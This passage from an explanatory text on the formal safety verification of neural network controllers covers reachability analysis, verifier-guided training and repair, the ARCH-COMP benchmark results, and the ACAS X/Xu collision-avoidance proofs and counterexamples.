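This is a smooth approximation of the smaller of the margins a and b. It is always below the smaller margin, by at most 0.69/κ, so smoothing never makes an unsafe state look safe.

They learned V from recordings of a real car driven at its limits, then used it as a cost while training a controller. In simulation and on a real vehicle, the controller reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the methods they compared it with. But the training limits only the expected cost, so the controller can still enter states that are unsafe according to V.

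A controller can fail even when V is correct. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, averaging the two safe actions steers it into the obstacle. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) train a *diffusion policy*, a type of network that can represent several separate groups of good actions, to choose among actions that the learned value function rates as safe. They tested its safety in experiments on simulated quadrotors and an F-16 fighter jet, but did not prove it.

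## Reachability proofs for neural network controllers

A trained neural network controller is a fixed function, so software can bound its outputs across a whole set of states. Forward reachability analysis combines these bounds with a model of the machine to check whether the closed loop can reach the failure set. A safety proof holds in the model even if the controller was trained with a badly designed reward.

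The software alternates between bounding the network's output and bounding the car's resulting motion. Suppose the car starts between 60 and 61 metres from the wall at 19 to 20 m/s, and the software finds that the network's acceleration lies between −4.2 and −3.8 m/s² everywhere in those ranges. A tenth of a second later, when the network next sets the acceleration, the speed is between 18.58 and 19.62 m/s and the distance between about 58.0 and 59.1 metres. The software then bounds the network's output over these new ranges, and continues until the car stops or the analysis reaches its time limit.

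### Bounding the network's output

Suppose a small network sets the car's braking, in m/s², to

ReLU(v − 10) − ReLU(v − 12)

The car then starts to brake above 10 m/s and never brakes harder than 2 m/s². For speeds from 11 to 13 m/s, the braking is between 1 and 2 m/s². The simplest software bounds each unit separately. The first unit lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so the software calculates a braking range of 0 to 3 m/s². This range is too wide because a braking of 0 would require the first unit to receive a speed of 11 m/s while the second receives 13 m/s.

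Better methods keep track of the shared input. Between 11 and 13 m/s, ReLU(v − 12) is at least v − 12 and at most (v − 11)/2. Substituting these linear bounds shows that the braking is at most (v − 10) − (v − 12), which is 2, and at least (v − 10) − (v − 11)/2, which is never below 1. The resulting braking range of 1 to 2 is exact here, but in a larger network the gaps between the units and their linear bounds add up from layer to layer. Exact methods such as mixed-integer programming avoid these gaps, but the problem is NP-complete, so they can become very slow for large networks.

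### Why the errors grow and most proofs cover a limited time

Errors compound from one step to the next. If the computed set of states is too large, the network's outputs over that set cover a wider range, which makes the next set larger still.

The shape used to enclose the set of possible states also affects how much the computed set overestimates the true one. A swinging pendulum's angle and speed rise and fall in turn, so a small square of possible states rotates over time. If one step turns the square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it has sides 1.41 times as long. Software that draws a new upright square after every step doubles the sides every two steps. After 20 steps, the computed square is about 1,000 times as wide as the true one, which has not grown. Most tools use shapes that can turn and bend with the set, which slows this growth but does not stop it.

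Engineers can also split the initial set into small pieces and analyse each one separately. Smaller pieces give tighter bounds, but dividing the range of each of six state variables into ten intervals produces a million pieces.

Because the errors grow, most proofs stop after a fixed number of steps. This limit can make a proof nearly worthless. A car that starts 110 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and never brakes passes a five-second safety proof, even though it hits the wall at 5.5 seconds. A proof can cover all time if the computed sets stop spreading. Once every state in the next set already belongs to the current one, further steps add no new states, so the controller is safe for ever if none of the sets so far overlaps the failure set.

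Proofs about the network alone avoid this growth, but they do not establish that the closed loop is safe. Suppose a verifier proves that, for every input, a network brakes fully whenever the wall is less than 30 metres away. A car that reaches 30 metres at 20 m/s still hits the wall at 10 m/s, because the property does not account for the car's stopping distance.

### What current tools can prove

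Researchers compare closed-loop verification tools in an annual friendly competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The organisers do not rank the tools, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them. These are the times three of the tools took to prove some of the requirements:

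| Task and time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring, 20 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, 1 s | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

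No tool is best on every task. CORA proves the quadrotor requirement about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which divides the set of initial states into 1,024 pieces, but CORA fails on the double pendulum. JuliaReach can prove the quadrotor requirement only for a set of initial states one hundredth as wide in each of six variables.

The docking requirement limits the spacecraft's speed to a constant plus a multiple of its distance from the target. Speed and distance are both nonlinear functions of the state variables, and no tool has yet proved the requirement for the competition's network. CORA's simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states it computes grows too large to be useful. JuliaReach can prove the requirement if it halves the range of initial speeds in both directions.

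The fourth tool, immrax, proved the cruise control requirement in 0.12 seconds, but for a slightly different system. It assumes that the network updates its action continuously, whereas the other tools assume that the network holds each action until the next update. This difference reversed the result for a single pendulum, where the other three tools proved the requirement with an update every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found that the same network fails when it updates continuously. A proof therefore applies to a controller running at a particular update rate.

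The networks have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach now needs 14 minutes for the double pendulum instead of 40. Sasaki and colleagues say that harder benchmarks would help drive further development.

### Training with the verifier

The navigation task also has a second network, trained to be easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts a network on individual states, but this one was trained on whole sets of states, with a penalty for outputs that vary widely within a set. CORA's verification time fell from 412 seconds with the first network to 2.3 seconds with the second, CROWN-Reach's fell from 135 to 22, and JuliaReach could prove the requirement for the first time.

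A verifier can also guide training directly. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) compute the current controller's reachable set and score it against the failure set. The score is the squared distance between the two sets or, if they overlap, minus the size of the overlap. A similar score measures progress towards the goal.

Training has to know how each score changes with the controller's settings θ, but a verifier does not supply a formula for this. The method therefore runs the verifier twice, on slightly changed settings θ + p and θ − p, and estimates the slope as

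(score at θ + p − score at θ − p) / 2p

If the car brakes at a constant rate θ from 20 m/s, starting 60 metres from the wall, it stops about 8.7 metres short at θ = 3.9 m/s² and about 11.2 metres short at θ = 4.1 m/s². The score rises from about 76 to about 126, so the slope is positive and training increases the braking rate.

When the score shows no overlap with the failure set, the verifier has proved safety for the whole initial set. Proving that the controller reaches the goal is harder, because an overlap between the reachable set and the goal shows only that some runs might arrive. The method therefore then searches for initial states from which every run provably reaches the goal. Wang and colleagues tested it on a linear cruise control system and a nonlinear oscillator. Each training step needs at least two complete reachability computations, which would be slow for tasks like the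 quadrotor.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Retraining can introduce new faults elsewhere, so Kresse and colleagues propose *ReachECO*, a repair method that changes the controller only where the failed proof requires it.

The method works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each. These controllers are trained by gradient descent, like ordinary networks, but the result can be written exactly as a digital circuit. The verifier can then look up the action in each cell instead of bounding a network's outputs.

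ReachECO computes the reachable sets step by step. When a set touches the failure set, it searches for another action in the last cell that avoids the failure. If no action works, it returns to the previous step and searches for one that is safe for two steps, then three, and so on. It also records regions from which it has shown that no available action avoids failure, so later searches can stop when they reach one. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment of actions to cells that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller.

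Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on a car following another car that drives at constant speed. Measured relative to the car in front, this is the same as the wall problem. They trained five controllers, and the initial set covered about 96% of the safe states in which the gap was closing. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time. When it was given only the failure set and could substitute only full braking, it took 19 seconds on average and changed the action in about 13% of the cells. When it was also given the exact unsafe set, it took 2 seconds and changed about 8%. Retraining the same kind of controller on the failures took 25 seconds and changed its behaviour almost everywhere.

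The mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repairs, so they did not reduce performance. Most of the changes were near the edge of the unsafe set, where braking late causes a crash.

In a docking task based on the competition's but with a larger initial set, ReachECO proved three controllers safe until they docked, which took more than 850 steps. One controller needed no repair. Another had failed in about a quarter of simulated runs, and ReachECO fixed it by changing 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000. The work, including the proofs, took between 15 and 65 minutes per controller. The competition's benchmark remains open because its network is a different kind of controller from these.

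In a third experiment, a simulated car avoided two obstacles in all 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Test runs almost never visited some of those cells, so the possible collision may have been real but rare, or only an error in the over-approximation. Kresse and colleagues do not determine which. They name larger systems as the main challenge, since all three tasks have few state variables.

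### ACAS X: from two costs to a lookup table

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X is much closer to practical use than these benchmarks. Its development included defining a cost function, deriving a controller from it, and attempting to prove the controller safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, which dates from the 1970s and has prevented several mid-air collisions. In 2002, however, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

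The system's failure set consists of *near mid-air collisions*, in which another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the aircraft carrying the system, the *ownship*. This forbidden zone is shaped like a hockey puck. ACAS X issues *advisories* to change or maintain vertical speed, for example to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and otherwise gives no instruction. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lists 16 advisories for encounters with one intruder. For most of them, the designers assume that the pilot responds within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more.

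The obvious objective would be to avoid near-collisions at any cost, but pilots would stop trusting a system that interrupted them constantly. The designers therefore gave a large negative reward to a near-collision and a small negative reward to an advisory. They modelled the encounter as a random process on a grid of states and worked backwards to calculate the expected total for each action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b)

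Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward of action a in state s, P is the probability of each next state s′, and the maximum is over the next actions b. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also works backwards on a grid, but it takes the smallest margin instead of adding rewards, and the worst disturbance instead of averaging over possible next states.

The ratio of the two penalties determines when the system issues an advisory. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an advisory and 10,000 for a near-collision. An advisory then raises the expected reward only if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than 1 in 10,000. The system would therefore issue an advisory that reduces the risk from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, but not one that halves it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

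Tuning the system means choosing this balance. Jeannin and colleagues explain that the two aims conflict, and that no design can meet both perfectly while the pilot's behaviour is unknown. Success is usually measured as an average. Evaluators simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the numbers of near-collisions (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

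The calculation produced a table with a score for each action at each grid point. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points and chooses the action with the highest score. It also applies some hand-written rules. The table divides a five-dimensional state space into 29,212,664 regions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) estimate in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases.

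### Safety conditions stated apart from the table

Jeannin and colleagues avoided those cases by first working out, without using the table, the states in which following each advisory prevents every near-collision. They then compared these states with the ones in which the table recommends that advisory.

A head-on encounter illustrates the calculation. The ownship is flying level when it receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A pilot who does the least that the advisory requires accelerates at a = 8.05 ft/s² until the aircraft climbs at 25 ft/s, which takes about 3.1 seconds. After t seconds the aircraft has gained a height of

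z(t) = at²/2 while it accelerates
z(t) = 25t − 25²/(2a) afterwards

Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, c the speed at which the two aircraft approach each other and h the intruder's height relative to the ownship at the start. The advisory is safe if, at every time t,

|r − ct| > 500 or z(t) − h > 100

Suppose the intruder is at the same height, 7,000 feet away, and the distance shrinks by 1,000 feet each second. After 6.5 seconds, the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. By then the ownship is about 124 feet higher if the pilot responds at once, so the advisory is safe. A pilot who takes the full five seconds to respond has gained only 9 feet by then. To allow for that delay, the system has to issue the advisory when the intruder is about 11,050 feet away.

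The condition must cover every permitted response, including climbing faster than the advisory requires. Under a climb advisory, an intruder above the ownship's path can therefore count as safe only if it has already passed.

The researchers used the same theorem prover as Fulton and Platzer, KeYmaera X, to prove that no near-collision occurs if each advisory satisfies its condition when the system issues it. The proof leaves the acceleration, puck size and other parameters as symbols, so it also covers later versions of the system. Its main assumption is that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

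Some advisories are meant to be safe only temporarily. "Do not climb", for example, may only prevent the situation from getting worse until a stronger advisory follows. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a more permissive condition, under which the pilot can follow the first advisory for a limited time if a later one can still prevent a near-collision.

When Jeannin and colleagues checked a core component of the then-current version of ACAS X, they found cases in which its advice conflicted with the theorem. In the example, a table that first recommended the climb at 9,000 feet would conflict with the condition for a five-second delay. A conflict does not prove that the table is wrong, because the aircraft may already be in a state where no advisory is guaranteed to work, or the designers may have accepted a small risk in exchange for fewer interruptions. The comparison shows where the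 conflicts occur, which a single average over all encounters cannot do. Jeannin and colleagues also report that the more permissive condition led them to find unexpected behaviour in the system.

### An intruder that changes course

The intruder's pilot may also react to the danger by turning or climbing in the same direction as the ownship. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treat the encounter as a game. The system issues an advisory that satisfies the safety condition, the ownship's pilot chooses an acceleration, and the intruder then chooses its own. The intruder can base its choice on the ownship's current one, as the opponent can in Mitchell and colleagues' formulation of reachability. A guarantee that holds for the intruder's worst choice also holds for any choice a confused pilot might make.

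The intruder's vertical acceleration must have a limit, because no strategy can escape an intruder that is more manoeuvrable than the ownship. In the head-on example, suppose the intruder accelerates upwards at 2 ft/s² and the ownship's pilot responds at once. The ownship's acceleration relative to the intruder then falls from 8.05 to 6.05 ft/s². If the pilot reaches and keeps a climb rate of 25 ft/s relative to the intruder, gaining 100 feet takes 6.1 seconds instead of 5.6.

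Cleaveland and colleagues prove conditions under which the ownship always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near-collision. They do this for a single advisory that lasts indefinitely, a single advisory that lasts for a limited time, and a sequence of advisories. The result is weaker in one respect than the earlier theorem, which covered every response that complies with the advisory, because the pilot now also has to choose the right response. However, the proof does not assume that the intruder flies straight, as the earlier one did.

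### Neural networks in place of the table

The tables were so large that researchers trained neural networks to imitate them. VerticalCAS, one of the competition's benchmarks, uses nine small networks of this kind, one for each previous advisory. In the test, the intruder is about 130 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The ownship must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds.

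Three tools obtained matching results, in less than half a second per case. With a medium response from the pilot, the networks pass when the ownship initially descends at 19.5 or 22.5 feet per second, and fail at 25.5 or 28.5. With the worst permitted response, which only CORA and CROWN-Reach tested, they pass only at 19.5. The test starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and ends 15 seconds before, so a violation means that they came too close in height while still far apart horizontally, which is not a near-collision. The benchmark is useful for comparing tools, but a failure is weak evidence that the aircraft would collide.

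Bak and Tran attempted a proof directly about near-collisions for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft that recommends turns instead of climbs. The prototype's designers had compressed a large table by a factor of about 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 units. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network is used. The prototype networks are a popular benchmark in verification research, but manufacturers install a different system in aircraft.

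Most earlier work on these networks proved properties of a single decision. One such property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this property does not show whether the turn comes early enough or what the network commands a second later.

### A search backwards from the near-collision zone

Bak and Tran's assumptions all favour the system. Sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the ownship keeps its speed and follows each command immediately and exactly. The ownship either flies straight or turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and the network selects a command every second. A real system would have to handle much more, so failure under these conditions is a serious fault.

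They also rounded the inputs before passing them to the network, initially to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, so the verifier can run it on each one. This works for a network of any size or design and avoids the errors that come from bounding its output.

The search starts in the near-collision zone, which the researchers divided into 1,267,200 combinations of position, speeds, heading, previous command and vertical motion. For each combination, the software calculates where the aircraft must have been a second earlier if the ownship was following a given command. It then runs the networks on the rounded states in that set and keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued that command. It repeats this process, going back one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, the combination is unreachable.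 If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a near-collision.

Bak and Tran replayed each path on the original networks without rounding, because rounding could have caused the fault. They usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute.

In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow ownship. The network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might solve this. In a more worrying case, the intruder was catching up from behind, and the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path. The network turned the ownship back into the path and caused a near-collision.

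A third case lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near-collision, the command changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the measured direction to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

### A proof for fast aircraft

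Many of the counterexamples involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety at higher speeds. They used finer rounding, to 250 feet and 50 feet per second, and proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server.

The result applies only at roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, faster than airliners normally fly. The researchers found a counterexample in the original system at 964 feet per second (about 1,060 km/h). The proof also applies only to the system with rounding, not to the original networks. A manufacturer could remove this restriction by adding the rounding to the aircraft's software, which Bak and Tran suggest might make certification easier.

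For fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, the method took 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, which is up to about two hours of processor time. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler system took 227 hours of processor time, roughly a hundred times as much.

### What 1.5 million simulations miss

Earlier evaluators had tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near-collision at about one in 10,000. The failures could have come from either the noise or the networks. Bak and Tran therefore ran batches of 1.5 million simulations without noise, choosing the starting states evenly across the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches with both aircraft at the same height and 100 in which the height difference was shrinking.

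| | Same height | Closing in height |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated near-collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship the backward search found | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When the two aircraft were at the same height, about one simulation in 88,000 ended in a near-collision. The average speeds in these cases were 133 feet per second for the ownship and 998 for the intruder. When the aircraft were closing in height, a batch of 1.5 million runs had about a 93% chance of producing no failures. Even 150 million runs produced no failure near the highest speeds at which the backward search found one. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that the system was safe above 500 feet per second.

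### Lower average risk and new collisions

Flying with the prototype may still be safer than flying without it, despite the counterexamples. Suppose that, without a collision-avoidance system, 1,000 out of a million encounters would end in a near-collision. If the system prevents 900 of these but causes 20 new ones, 120 remain. The average risk has fallen by 88%, but in 20 encounters the system put an aircraft in danger that would otherwise have been safe, as in the case where the intruder came from behind. The usual comparison of totals with and without the system shows only the net reduction of 880.

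The original objective has the same weakness, because the table's scores are averages over what the designers' model expects to happen, and rare encounters have little influence on them. An encounter between a slow ownship and an intruder approaching at about 1,100 km/h may be very rare. A controller can therefore be nearly optimal under its cost function and still violate the rule "never steer into a near-collision".

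Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table they compress, so their results do not show how much of the fault comes from the objective. A turn that starts too late because of the limited range could also occur with the table. The jump from −180 to 180 degrees may instead come from the compression, since a table can store the same scores at both ends. Distinguishing the two causes would require running the same encounters with the original table in control.
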